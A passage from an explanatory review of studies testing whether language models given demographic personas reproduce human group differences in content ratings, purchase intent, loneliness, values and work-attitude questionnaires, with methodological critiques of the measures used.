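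The near-zero average combines opposite effects on different groups. In instruct models, personas improved the match with ratings from men, white raters, and raters whose education ended with high school or a college degree, but worsened it for women, Black and Asian raters, and people with graduate degrees. Most of the worsening was in offensiveness ratings, where the match score fell by 0.035 for women, 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. Personas did not worsen the match with minority groups on politeness.

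In instruct models, none of the eight age bins had an average effect distinguishable from zero. Occhipinti and colleagues do not report how much the ratings changed for each age, so the models may have ignored age, or helpful and harmful shifts may have cancelled out. When they rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the model states its own profile, the average effect turned negative for all sixteen groups, including every age bin.

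They do report how far the ratings moved for gender. Subtracting the male persona's shift from the female persona's gives the effect of a counterfactual swap. Converted to the five-point scale, the gaps are:

| Women's average minus men's | People | Instruct models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | −0.01 | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Politeness | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Intimacy | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.03 |

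Extra words in the prompt can't explain the gender gap in the offensiveness row, which is 0.17 points averaged over a dozen models and 1,500 comments, because the two prompts differ only in the gender they state. Instruct models do respond to the meaning of "woman", but they apply a stereotype that women take more offence, which the ratings from women in POPQUORN did not support. On intimacy, instruct models got the direction of the gender difference right but only about half its size.

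Much of the remaining change in ratings has little to do with the group named in the prompt. With a persona, instruct models tended to give higher offensiveness ratings, which moved them further from the human ratings. Base models had overestimated offensiveness, and a persona tended to lower their ratings and bring them closer to the human ones. The more a persona raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the more the match with human ratings worsened, with a correlation of −0.93. For politeness, almost any increase improved the match, because the models averaged about 2.5 without a persona and people averaged 3.3. Only five of eleven personas moved the politeness ratings in the direction in which the group's own ratings differed from everyone else's.

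This also explains how a persona can produce the right shift and still worsen the match with human ratings. Black men rated the comments 0.24 points above the overall average, and the corresponding persona raised instruct models' ratings by 0.25, but this took the models' ratings further from the human ones. For Black women, the human difference was again 0.24, but the models' ratings shifted by 0.42.

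Occhipinti and colleagues also compared each model's single most likely rating with the group's most common one, to check that these results did not depend on how widely a model spreads its probabilities. The base models' average gain grew from 0.014 to 0.032, and the instruct models' stayed near zero. The study has no placebo condition, such as telling a model that its favourite colour is green. An instruct model might also rate comments as more offensive when given that detail, so testing it would help to show how much of the common upward shift comes from mentioning demographics at all.

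### The case for the method and the case against

Some results favor persona prompts. Beck and colleagues found accuracy gains, base models improved for every group, and on some survey questions a model recovered four fifths of what a regression could explain. But the results of Sun and colleagues were split evenly between better and worse, and instruct models did worse for women and Black raters.

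These findings conflict less than they seem to because they come from different tests. Beck and colleagues got their largest gains when they pooled several personas and compared the result with the majority label. A persona can improve that score by correcting a model's general tendency to rate too high or too low, or just by adding votes. The unfavourable results come mostly from testing whether a female persona's ratings match those of women. Someone who only wants more accurate labels may reasonably use personas if they help on a test sample, whatever the reason. But learning what women or people over 60 think requires the stricter test of matching that group's ratings, and personas mostly fail it on these tasks.

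The survey result is solid, but it applies where personal details predict the answer well, and gender and age rarely predict ratings of comments and emails well. Choosing better attributes may help. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which the three most important attributes did as well as a much longer profile. It also cites tests in which irrelevant details, such as names and colour preferences, cut performance on objective tasks by up to 30 percentage points.

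Personas may also help find texts that people will disagree about, which doesn't require each persona to represent its group correctly. Beck and colleagues compared the texts on which the personas' answers differed with those on which human raters differed. Flan-T5 did best, with an average F1 score of 0.62 across the seven collections, though it was not among the most accurate models at labelling.

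*Beyond Demographics* found that models trained on relevant examples of human ratings predicted how particular people would rate a text better than models prompted with only a description of the rater.

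## Purchase ratings from simulated shoppers

Companies often test a product idea by describing it to a panel of consumers and asking how likely they are to buy it. These surveys have produced the most favourable evidence for simulated respondents. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Maier, Rismal and colleagues gave two models the age, gender and other details of real panel members and asked them to rate the products the panel had rated. Agreement between the models' average ratings and the panel's was about 90 per cent of the agreement between two halves of the panel.

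Seven of the nine authors work for PyMC Labs, a data science consultancy, and the other two for Colgate-Palmolive. Both companies stand to gain if the method works, because Colgate-Palmolive pays for consumer panels and PyMC Labs could sell the alternative to clients. They have published the code for their rating method.

### The surveys

The data come from 57 surveys by a large, unnamed personal care company. In each survey, between 150 and 400 Americans saw one product idea and rated how likely they were to buy it on a scale from 1 to 5. The surveys had 9,300 participants in all, and nobody took part in more than one.

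GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash simulated each of these people. The prompt included whatever the company knew about the person, which was usually age, gender and location, and less often income. Ethnicity was available in only nine surveys. The model was then given the same slide the person had seen, which described the product and often included a picture.

People liked almost all the products, giving them an average rating of 4.0. The standard deviation between products was only 0.1 or 0.2 (the study gives both figures), so a model has to detect differences of one or two tenths of a point to rank them correctly.

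### Three ways to get a rating

In a direct rating, the model outputs a single number. Both models nearly always gave a 3, sometimes a 2 or 4, and almost never a 1 or 5, whereas most people gave a 4 or 5.

In a follow-up rating, the model first writes a short reply in the shopper's voice. The same model then converts the reply into a number in a new call, using some examples and instructions to act as an expert in rating scales.

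Semantic similarity rating also starts from a written reply but uses no second judgement by the model. An embedding model, which converts text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, processes the reply and five reference sentences, one for each rating. The references run from a statement that a purchase is unlikely to a statement that it is likely. The method measures how close the reply is to each reference, subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, and divides the results by their total so that they add up to one. Here is an example with invented similarities for the reply "I might try it if it were cheaper":

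| Rating | Similarity to reference | After subtracting 0.52 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The average rating for this reply is 3.25. The subtraction is needed because embedding models place "very likely" and "very unlikely" close together, so the raw similarities would give five almost equal probabilities. Maier and colleagues wrote six sets of reference sentences and averaged the results.

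### Matching the distribution and ranking the products

One of the study's two scores, distributional similarity, compares the spread of people's and simulated shoppers' ratings for each product. For each rating, it takes the share of each group that answered at or below that rating, then subtracts the largest difference between the groups from 1. If 25 per cent of people choose 3 or lower and every simulated shopper chooses 3, the largest difference is 100 − 25 = 75 percentage points, and the similarity is 0.25. GPT-4o's direct ratings scored 0.26.

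Correlation attainment measures how well the models tell popular products from unpopular ones. Even a second human panel would not reproduce the first panel's averages exactly, so the researchers split each panel in half at random, correlated the two sets of product averages, and repeated this 2,000 times. They did the same with one human half and an equally large sample of simulated shoppers. Then:

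correlation attainment = average model–human correlation ÷ average human–human correlation

The results with images of the products were:

| Method | GPT-4o, attainment | GPT-4o, similarity | Gemini, attainment | Gemini, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 82% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Follow-up rating | 85% | 0.72 | 92% | 0.59 |
| Semantic similarity rating | 90% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.80 |

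On the full panels, the correlation between GPT-4o's product averages and people's was 0.72, so the model accounted for about half of the variation between products. An attainment of 90 per cent does not mean that the model predicted 90 per cent of answers, let alone of purchases. A model could also score above 100 per cent, although the study treats that as the maximum. Half a panel gives a noisy estimate of a product's popularity, so a model that knew the true averages would agree with each half better than the halves agree with each other. The study's figures imply a correlation of about 0.75 between halves, so a perfect model would score √0.75 ÷ 0.75, or about 115 per cent.

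Semantic similarity rating improves the distribution much more reliably than it improves the ranking. When GPT-4o read a text description instead of seeing the image, its direct ratings reached 90 per cent attainment, compared with 83 per cent for semantic similarity rating. The formula itself produces part of the improvement in the distribution. Even if every simulated shopper wrote the same reply as in the example above, the panel's ratings would still be spread from 2 to 5. A realistic distribution is therefore weak evidence that the simulated shoppers differ from one another as people do.

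Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference sentences by hand on these same 57 surveys and acknowledge that the sentences may work less well elsewhere. They also tried other models, including Gemini 2.5 and o3, before choosing the two that answered most consistently.

### Age, income and gender

Among people, the youngest and oldest groups were less inclined to buy than the middle-aged. GPT-4o's simulated shoppers showed the same pattern. Gemini's younger shoppers were also less inclined to buy than its middle-aged ones, but its older shoppers gave about the same ratings as the middle-aged.

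This is better evidence for age personas than the labelling and rating tasks provided, but differences between products may account for some of the age pattern. Each product had its own panel, and each simulated shopper rated the same product as its real counterpart. If older people happened to see less attractive products, both their average rating and that of their simulated counterparts would be lower, even if the model ignored age. Products alone are unlikely to explain GPT-4o's result, because Gemini's older shoppers saw the same products and showed no drop. But age is also correlated with income, which many of the prompts stated. Changing only the stated age in each prompt would show how much of the peak comes from age itself.

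Income had a clearer effect. Respondents had described their finances by choosing one of six options, four of which suggested money problems. People who chose one of these four were less inclined to buy, and both models reproduced the difference. One of the four had a very strong effect on GPT-4o's ratings, possibly because it included the phrase "in danger".

The models reproduced differences between men and women less well, but gender made little difference to the ratings of either people or simulated shoppers. These averages cover all 57 products, so they could hide cases where men preferred one product and women another. The results for region were similar. Maier and colleagues advise caution about conclusions for subgroups and say that the models did not consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity.

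As in Hu and Collier's tests, the personas worked better for a characteristic that affects people's answers (income) than for one that hardly affects them.

### Removing the demographics

Maier and colleagues also ran the models with a baseline prompt that left out all the demographic details. They expected worse results, and for the ranking of products they got them. The distribution of ratings, however, moved closer to people's:

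| Semantic similarity rating | Attainment with demographics | Attainment without | Similarity with | Similarity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | 83% | 47% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Gemini, text | 73% | 57% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Gemini, image | 91% | 16% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Gemini, image, best references | 92% | 50% | 0.82 | 0.91 |

In the text, the researchers highlight the last row, which uses whichever set of reference sentences scored best in each condition. When they average all six sets, Gemini's attainment falls much further, to 16 per cent. With follow-up ratings, it falls from 92 to 64 per cent. The size of the drop depends heavily on how the researchers turn replies into numbers, but attainment falls in every comparison they ran.

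The average ratings help to explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions. Without demographics, Gemini's average for the image version was 3.94, close to the human average of 4.0, and its ratings were about the same for every product, with a standard deviation between products of only 0.08. Because people also liked nearly every product, the distribution for each product was realistic, but the ratings gave hardly any information about which product was best. Adding the demographics lowered the average by 0.43, to 3.51, and raised the standard deviation between products to 0.42. The ratings were then too low overall, but they were lower for the products that people liked less.

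Personas would therefore help a company choose between products, but a company that wants to know what share of people would give a typical product a 4 or 5 might do better without them. A researcher who checked only the distribution of ratings would have preferred the prompt without personas, even though it lost most of the product ranking.

Maier and colleagues suggest that a model without a detailed persona rates everything positively and makes little use of the product description. Income is another plausible explanation, since a shopper short of money has a reason to object to an expensive product. The demographics may also help by describing each product's panel. If one product happened to get a poorer panel, both its human and simulated ratings would tend to be lower, whatever the product was like.

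To test how well basic information alone could predict purchase ratings, the researchers trained LightGBM, a conventional machine learning program, on half of the surveys. They gave it five demographic characteristics and each product's category, price tier and source. On the other half of the surveys, LightGBM reached 65 per cent attainment, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-4o with semantic similarity rating. GPT-4o must therefore have got useful information from the product descriptions as well.

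Because the researchers removed all the demographics together, the experiment cannot show what gender or age contributed. Removing one attribute at a time would separate their effects. The researchers did not test a placebo attribute either.

### Tests by other researchers

*Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest independent test of semantic similarity rating against human answers. GPT-4o played 461 American soft drink buyers, given each person's age, gender, education, occupation, finances and several other details. The buyers and their simulated counterparts said which of eight brands they knew, would consider and bought, then rated the brands they had picked on seven-point scales.

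The simulated choices matched the real ones about 79 per cent of the time. Direct ratings were off by 1.2 points on average and were too positive and too uniform. Semantic similarity rating made the answers more varied, but they remained more positive and more uniform than people's. This version of the method assigned each reply the single closest rating instead of spreading it over the scale, which may be one reason it produced less variety than Maier and colleagues' version.

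GPT-4o's direct ratings were too low in the personal care surveys but too high here, so a correction developed on one kind of product could make the ratings of another kind worse. Kaiser and colleagues do not report results by gender or age, and did not test how well the method ranks new product ideas, so their study only partly replicates the original.

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) tested only the step that turns a written reply into a number. On 69 test replies, semantic similarity rating picked the expected rating in about two thirds of cases and came within one point in 91 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o picked the expected rating more often when they rated the replies directly, in 87 and 83 per cent of cases. Accuracy was 29 percentage points higher when the reference sentences used everyday wording instead of formal survey language.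 The chosen set-up had matched 88 per cent of the 17 replies used to develop it, so its accuracy fell by more than 20 points on the 69 test replies. Maier and colleagues adjusted their reference sentences by hand, so their method might lose accuracy in a similar way on new surveys.

The written replies also appeal to companies because they seem to explain why a shopper likes or dislikes a product. Maier and colleagues found them much more detailed than the comments people left. But in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) found that simulated reasons often repeat the sales pitch. They showed three sunscreen ideas to 94 Indian women aged 22 to 40 and asked them to explain their ratings. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin. A model given the same product might list the natural ingredients as a reason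 to buy, because the advertisement presents them that way.

Pandey and Jajoo also tested whether the reasons helped to predict the women's ratings. A statistical model given each woman's background, personality and sunscreen habits, along with the product details, had an average error of 0.86 points. Adding the reasons the women had written reduced this to 0.63. On 30 difficult cases, the average error was 2.28 points with reasons generated by a language model, compared with 1.76 with the reasons left blank. The women wrote their reasons after giving their ratings, which partly explains why those reasons predicted the ratings so well. The comparison with blank reasons doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that the generated reasons were misleading.

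A simulation that gives the same answer when repeated isn't necessarily accurate either. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran a survey about plant-based meat in three successive weeks, with a new sample of people each time and 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on their research group's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), reports that the stability of the simulated samples depended on how the researchers generated them. The samples passed 59 per cent of the consistency checks between weeks when a single prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, 75 per cent when respondents were generated one after another, and 86 per cent when the researchers created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample. The human samples passed 87 per cent.

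Agreement with the human answers improved much less and stayed below 0.50 in nearly all conditions. The simulated samples' demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable from week to week, but their opinions of the products and the relationships between their answers were less so. A company would need to know such relationships, like the link between age and willingness to buy, to decide which customers to approach.

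These results don't directly contradict the personal care study. Maier and colleagues copied the details of real respondents, so their simulated panels had the right mix of ages and genders wherever those details were known. The models in the plant-based meat study generated their own respondents, so the mix itself could be wrong. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) distinguish errors in the mix of customers from errors in the answers those customers give. If a simulated panel has too many young city dwellers, a researcher can give them less weight in the average. But if the model exaggerates how much young city dwellers want the product, reweighting doesn't correct the error, and the researcher needs answers from real people.

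## Psychological questionnaires: loneliness by age and work attitudes by gender

Psychological questionnaires ask people about themselves rather than about tweets, emails or products. On some of these questionnaires, answers differ greatly by age, so a model given an age persona has a larger difference to reproduce, and its mistakes are easier to detect.

### Loneliness in younger and older adults

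*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) tested age personas on a short loneliness scale. The scale's three questions ask how often people feel they lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. Each answer scores 1 (hardly ever or never), 2 (some of the time) or 3 (often), so the total runs from 3 to 9.

The human answers come from the 2022 EU Loneliness Survey. In France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, the survey used panels recruited by random phone dialling or random selection of addresses, which represent the population better than panels of volunteers. Li and colleagues compared people aged 18–34 with people aged 65 or older, 1,720 in total. In all four countries, the older group was less lonely by 0.89 to 1.30 points.

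The persona prompt gave a country, an age group and the date (late 2022), and nothing else. Mistral Small 4, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash each answered 50 times for every combination of country, age group and wording, with three wordings of the instruction. The average scores were:

| Country | Answers from | 18–34 | 65 or older | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | People | 5.05 | 4.06 | −1.00 |
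| France | Mistral | 5.09 | 6.02 | +0.93 |
| France | Terra | 5.43 | 5.19 | −0.23 |
| France | DeepSeek | 4.34 | 3.40 | −0.93 |
| Italy | People | 5.09 | 4.19 | −0.89 |
| Italy | Mistral | 4.80 | 6.03 | +1.23 |
| Italy | Terra | 5.33 | 5.98 | +0.65 |
| Italy | DeepSeek | 4.27 | 3.41 | −0.86 |
| Poland | People | 5.38 | 4.27 | −1.10 |
| Poland | Mistral | 4.90 | 6.27 | +1.37 |
| Poland | Terra | 5.61 | 6.00 | +0.39 |
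| Poland | DeepSeek | 4.37 | 3.74 | −0.63 |
| Sweden | People | 5.25 | 3.95 | −1.30 |
| Sweden | Mistral | 4.76 | 4.80 | +0.03 |
| Sweden | Terra | 5.04 | 4.57 | −0.47 |
| Sweden | DeepSeek | 4.11 | 3.37 | −0.74 |

Only DeepSeek correctly reproduced which age group was lonelier in all four countries. With Mistral, the older group came out lonelier than the younger one in France, Italy and Poland, and equally lonely in Sweden. Terra reversed the real order in Italy and Poland. It kept the order in France and Sweden, but shrank the gap to about a quarter of its real size in France and about a third in Sweden.

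Most of Mistral's and Terra's error comes from the older persona. In France, Mistral's younger persona averaged 5.09, almost the same as real young adults, but its older persona averaged 6.02, compared with 4.06 for real older adults. Across the four countries, the two models overestimated the older group's loneliness by 0.6 to 2.0 points and were off by about half a point or less for the younger group.

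Four of the eight averages that Li and colleagues report for older adults are within 0.03 points of 6, the total for someone who answers "some of the time" to all three questions. A model that gave those answers nearly every time would average about 6, but the paper does not report how much the scores varied.

These errors fit the stereotype that old people are lonely. Li and colleagues cite a German study by Luhmann and Hawkley that found higher loneliness among young adults as well as among the very old, and an international online survey in which loneliness fell with age. The experiment cannot show that the stereotype caused the errors. For example, "aged 65 or older" might lead a model to answer as a 90-year-old would, and the very old were lonelier in the German study. Repeating the test with exact ages, such as 67 and 90, would help settle this.

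Li and colleagues also ran a baseline prompt without the sentence about age. The baseline gives one average for both age groups, so its typical error cannot be smaller than half the gap between the two human groups, or 0.50 points in France. Mistral's baseline had this minimum error in France, Italy and Poland, so its average lay between those of the two human groups. Stating the age at least doubled Mistral's error in all three countries, for instance from 0.50 to 1.00 in France. Terra's error rose in France and Poland, barely changed in Italy and fell in Sweden.

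DeepSeek's errors fell when the prompt stated an age, but its personas still reported less loneliness than real people in both age groups. In France, its averages were 0.71 points too low for younger adults and 0.66 too low for older ones. Because these errors are nearly equal, the gap between the two groups was almost correct. DeepSeek's older personas averaged only 3.4 to 3.7 on a scale that starts at 3, so a charity using them to estimate how many older people need help would identify very few.

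With one of the three wordings, DeepSeek gave only 41 to 44 usable answers out of 50 per country for the older persona. Several of the discarded answers contained low scores. Including them would not have changed the result much, because the average was already close to the minimum.

### Estimating a group's answers instead of playing its members

In a separate test, Li and colleagues asked the models to estimate what share of each age group would get each total from 3 to 9. This is direct estimation, and the model does not play anyone. The gaps between older and younger adults were:

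| Country | People | Mistral, role-play | Mistral, direct | Terra, role-play | Terra, direct | DeepSeek, role-play | DeepSeek, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | +0.93 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.37 |
| Italy | −0.89 | +1.23 | +0.05 | +0.65 | −0.85 | −0.86 | −0.31 |
| Poland | −1.10 | +1.37 | −0.14 | +0.39 | −0.59 | −0.63 | −0.41 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.47 | −0.69 | −0.74 | −0.23 |

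In France, Terra's direct estimate of the age gap was −0.95, close to the human −1.00, but its role-play gave only −0.23. The gap shrank because role-play raised the average for older adults (from 3.99 to 5.19) more than the average for younger adults (from 4.95 to 5.43). Terra's direct estimates for older adults were within about 0.1 points of the human average in every country, so a lack of information about this age group doesn't explain the role-play errors.

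Mistral, by contrast, got the age difference wrong even without role-play, since its direct estimates showed almost no age gap in any country. With role-play, its answers showed a gap in the wrong direction.

Terra's gap of −0.23 in France varies with how the prompt is written. The gap was +0.50 when the instruction told the model to answer "as" a French adult and −0.82 when it told the model to take that adult's perspective. In Sweden the same two wordings gave −1.70 and +0.90, so neither is reliably better. In a small test with six answers per age group, reversing the order of the response options changed Terra's French gap from +0.50 to −1.67. The reversals in Italy and Poland are more robust, since both Mistral and Terra showed them with all three wordings.

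The human gap is uncertain too. The EU survey also included a sample from online consumer panels, in which the French gap was only −0.52. By this figure, Terra's role-play is slightly more accurate than its direct estimate. In Italy, Poland and Sweden, Terra's direct estimate is more accurate with either sample.

Direct estimation also changes two things at once. The model no longer plays a person, and it gives a whole distribution instead of one set of answers. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, tested these changes separately, using questions that let people tick several options. Doudkin, who works for the company Minds AI Labs, created panels of up to 500 personas, each with a gender, an age band, a region and an education level. (The main results cover two American questions and one German one.)

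When each persona ticked its options, the panels' figures were off by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Asking the same models directly what share of the population would tick each option reduced the average error to 6.3 points and was more accurate in all nine comparisons. A third method, which asked each persona how likely it was to tick each option, had an average error of 5.3 points but beat the direct question in only four of the nine comparisons.

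The personas did about as well as direct estimation once they no longer had to give a single answer, which suggests that this requirement causes much of the error. If "no" is the most likely answer for people of every age, region and education level, a persona that always gives the most likely answer will never answer "yes". In two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22 per cent of real respondents had. Always giving the most likely answer could also explain why so many of the older personas' loneliness scores average about 6.

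A good direct estimate may also come partly from published results in a model's training data. Doudkin calculated previously unpublished figures for three narrow demographic groups. For these, neither the panels nor the direct question did better than reusing the national figures. The EU loneliness survey dates from 2022, and Li and colleagues could not check whether the models had been trained on its findings.

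### Age and gender on a values questionnaire

Age personas sometimes shift answers in the right direction. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave seven open models a 40-item questionnaire on ten basic values, including benevolence, power and hedonism. They recorded how each persona shifted the ten scores from the baseline and used cosine similarity to compare that pattern with group differences in the European Social Survey. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two patterns match in everything but size, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

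The similarity was 0.95 for a persona aged 20–39 and 0.89 for one aged 80 or over. It was 0.68 for the male persona and only 0.06 for the female one. A shorter, 21-item version of the questionnaire gave lower figures for the two age personas (0.60 and 0.82) and the male persona (0.42), but a higher one for the female persona (0.13). Because each persona is compared with the baseline, these figures do not measure the effect of changing "man" to "woman".

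The shifts were also too large, averaging more than three times the size of the human differences across eight personas, including political and educational ones. The models exaggerated real age differences in values, whereas on loneliness two of the three models tended to shrink or reverse them. This may be because popular beliefs about age are broadly correct for values but not for loneliness, though neither study tested this.

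Song and colleagues then checked whether the same personas affected the models' replies to everyday requests for advice or opinions. They took replies that earlier research had linked to particular values and measured the probability each model assigned to them. The personas changed these probabilities, but the changes did not resemble the human differences (average similarity −0.03). A questionnaire item about being forgiving obviously measures that trait, and the models could usually identify the trait or value behind such items, but they could rarely do so for the everyday replies. A model given an older persona may therefore answer a questionnaire much as an older person would without giving the advice an older person would give.

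### Swapping gender on employees' profiles

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tests the effect of gender more directly, with a counterfactual swap. It uses a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees that Šarkauskaitė carried out for a master's thesis in March and April 2020. The employees answered 68 questions about their work performance, work engagement and attitudes to organisational change. The survey has 12 subscales, each the average of several related questions.

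The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees. A profile listed gender, age, education, job role, length of service and several facts about the organisation, including how much it had recently changed. The models answered the whole questionnaire in Lithuanian, once with the real profile and once with a single field swapped. The shifts below are averages over the 12 subscales, ignoring their sign, in units of the human standard deviation:

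| Field swapped | Average shift in models | Range across models | Average difference among people | Shifts in the same direction as people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.01–0.15 | 0.11 | about half |
| Education (university or secondary) | 0.33 | 0.14–0.64 | 0.44 | 99.8% |
| Job role (manager or not) | 0.49 | 0.18–0.98 | 0.46 | 99.6% |

Gender had the smallest effect in all 37 models. The direction of its effect matched the human data only half the time, as it would by chance.

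Those human data provide very little evidence about gender differences, however. Of the 263 employees, 76 per cent were women, so about 63 were men. Even if men and women in the wider population did not differ at all, samples of 200 women and 63 men would differ by chance, with a standard error of √(1/200 + 1/63), or about 0.144 standard deviations. Ignoring sign, the average chance difference is 0.8 times the standard error, or 0.115. The observed average of 0.11 is what one would expect if there were no gender difference.

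The survey also cannot rule out a gender difference. With this many respondents, it would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report a similar limit (0.45) for their group comparisons in general. They correctly say that the human data do not support the models' gender effect, but a sample this small would not reliably detect a real difference of 0.06. The study shows that these models react little to gender on these profiles, but it cannot show whether they react too much, too little or in the wrong direction.

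Part of the 0.06 shift is probably random variation between runs, since the sign is ignored and random changes in either direction add to it. For seven of the 37 models, swapping the gender changed the answers no more than running the same profile twice would be expected to.

The human figures for education are also weak. Only 15 respondents had secondary education, and none of the 12 differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The figures for job role have the best support, with seven significant differences.

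On average, the models matched the human difference between managers and other staff almost exactly. But the human figure of 0.46 includes the effects of any differences in age, education and length of service, which the swap held fixed. If these differences account for part of the human gap, the models overstated the effect of the role itself.

The simulated answers also varied much less than people's. On questions about performance and engagement, the median model's standard deviation was about half the human one. If the subscale scores were equally compressed, a shift of 0.49 human standard deviations would equal about one standard deviation of the model's scores. By the formula for two groups of equal size, job role would then explain roughly 19 per cent of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 5 per cent in people's, which would make the models' answers stereotyped.

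### Why gender had so little effect

The length of the profile may be one reason, since Zhou and colleagues found that a detailed profile weakens the effect of each trait, at least in models without their final training. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did not swap gender in a short persona, so their 0.06 is weak evidence about the effect of a prompt that gives only a gender and an age.

A single persona field can dominate a model's answers. In one test, 31 models responded to the statement "I don't like changes" 20 times for each of 30 employees. Their answers had a correlation of −0.72 with how personally relevant the employee had said the recent changes were, compared with −0.14 among the 263 real employees. The models nearly always treated someone who called the changes irrelevant as someone who dislikes change. Their answers barely correlated with the same employee's actual answers (0.05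 on average).

GPT-5.4 mini hardly used the profile on this question. It answered "2" in 552 of 560 cases. Its average of 1.99 was close to the human average of 2.07, although the human answers ranged from 1 to 4.

Gender and age did improve the simulated sample as a whole. The study scores each sample from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the human data, including the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions and the differences between groups. Adding only gender and age to a prompt with no profile raised the average score from about 0.52 to 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full profile. But without a profile, every simulated employee gets the same prompt, so the answers differ only at random. Any detail that varies between employees might improve the score, and the researchers did not test an irrelevant attribute for comparison.

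The profiles could give the models little help in predicting people's answers. In a follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) predicted each person's answers from the same profile fields, using a regression fitted to other respondents. The regression was only 1.0 per cent better than a forecast that ignored the profile and used how often other people gave each answer. Newer models did not resemble the human sample more closely than older ones. The latest release scored clearly below an earlier one in five of ten product lines and clearly above in none.

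### Two ways to measure the same swap

Besides the shift, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report a paired Cohen's d for each swap. To calculate it, they take the change in each profile's score, average the changes over all the profiles, and divide by the standard deviation of the changes:

paired d = average change ÷ standard deviation of the changes

The result depends on how uniform the changes are as well as on how large they are. Two invented swaps show the problem:

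| | Change in half the profiles | Change in the other half | Average change | Standard deviation of changes | Paired d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A | 0.00 | +0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Swap B | −0.50 | +1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

Swap B moves the average score ten times as far as swap A, but its paired d is half of A's. A researcher who ranked the swaps by paired d would conclude that A matters more.

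The same thing happens between models in the real results. Swapping the job role moved DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers by 0.77 human standard deviations and GPT-5.5's by 0.50. GPT-5.5 still had the larger paired d (1.78, compared with 0.81 for DeepSeek) because it changed its answers by a similar amount for every employee. For gender, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest paired d (0.40) with a shift of 0.10, while Nemotron 3 Super had a larger shift (0.14) but a paired d of 0.21.

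Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that the two measures can also rank the gender, education and job role swaps differently, but in their own averages the order is the same in all 37 models.

Only the shift can be compared with human data, because a paired d would require the same person to answer as both a woman and a man, and no survey respondent did so.

### Larger shifts behind a small average

An average of 0.06 over 12 subscales is compatible with a much larger effect on one of them. If a gender swap moved one subscale by 0.27 standard deviations and the other eleven by 0.04 each, the average would still be 0.06. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report 0.27 as the largest gender shift on a single subscale.

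Changes can also cancel out within a subscale, because a subscale score averages the answers to several questions. Suppose changing "man" to "woman" raises the answer to one question by half a point and lowers the answer to another by the same amount. The subscale score stays the same, so the swap appears to have no effect. The same can happen across employees if the swap raises managers' scores and lowers those of other staff.

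The study does not report gender shifts for individual questions. The average shift over all 12 subscales could be far smaller than the shift on a particular question, so a researcher who plans to use only one or two questions from such a questionnaire would need to test the gender swap on those questions.

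## Attitude surveys: are group differences exaggerated or flattened?

On the loneliness and work questionnaires, models often shrank, reversed or missed the differences between groups, while on the values questionnaire they exaggerated them. Several studies from the second half of 2026 tested simulated respondents on surveys of political and social attitudes. Here too, some found that models exaggerate group differences, and others found that models flatten them.

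Most of these studies cover many attributes, and their main results concern politics, country, religion or race. Results for sex (the surveys' usual term) and age are harder to find.

### The stereotyping index

Chen and colleagues make the most detailed case for exaggeration. They took 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. For each question, they gave four models the profiles of about 100 real respondents and asked them to predict each person's answer. The American profiles listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The international ones listed country, age group, sex, education and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. The researchers asked for a single answer in one version of the prompt and a probability for every option in another.

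Their stereotyping index compares eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains, between the model and people:

stereotyping index = η² in the model's answers − η² in people's answers

One of the American questions is whether everyone is better off if the man has the career and the woman looks after the home. Political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in people's answers and 60 to 69 per cent in the models', so the index is between 0.50 and 0.59. If there were just two groups of equal size whose answers followed bell curves, the curves would overlap by about 74 per cent at an eta-squared of 0.10 and about 17 per cent at 0.65, where one could usually guess a person's group from the answer alone.

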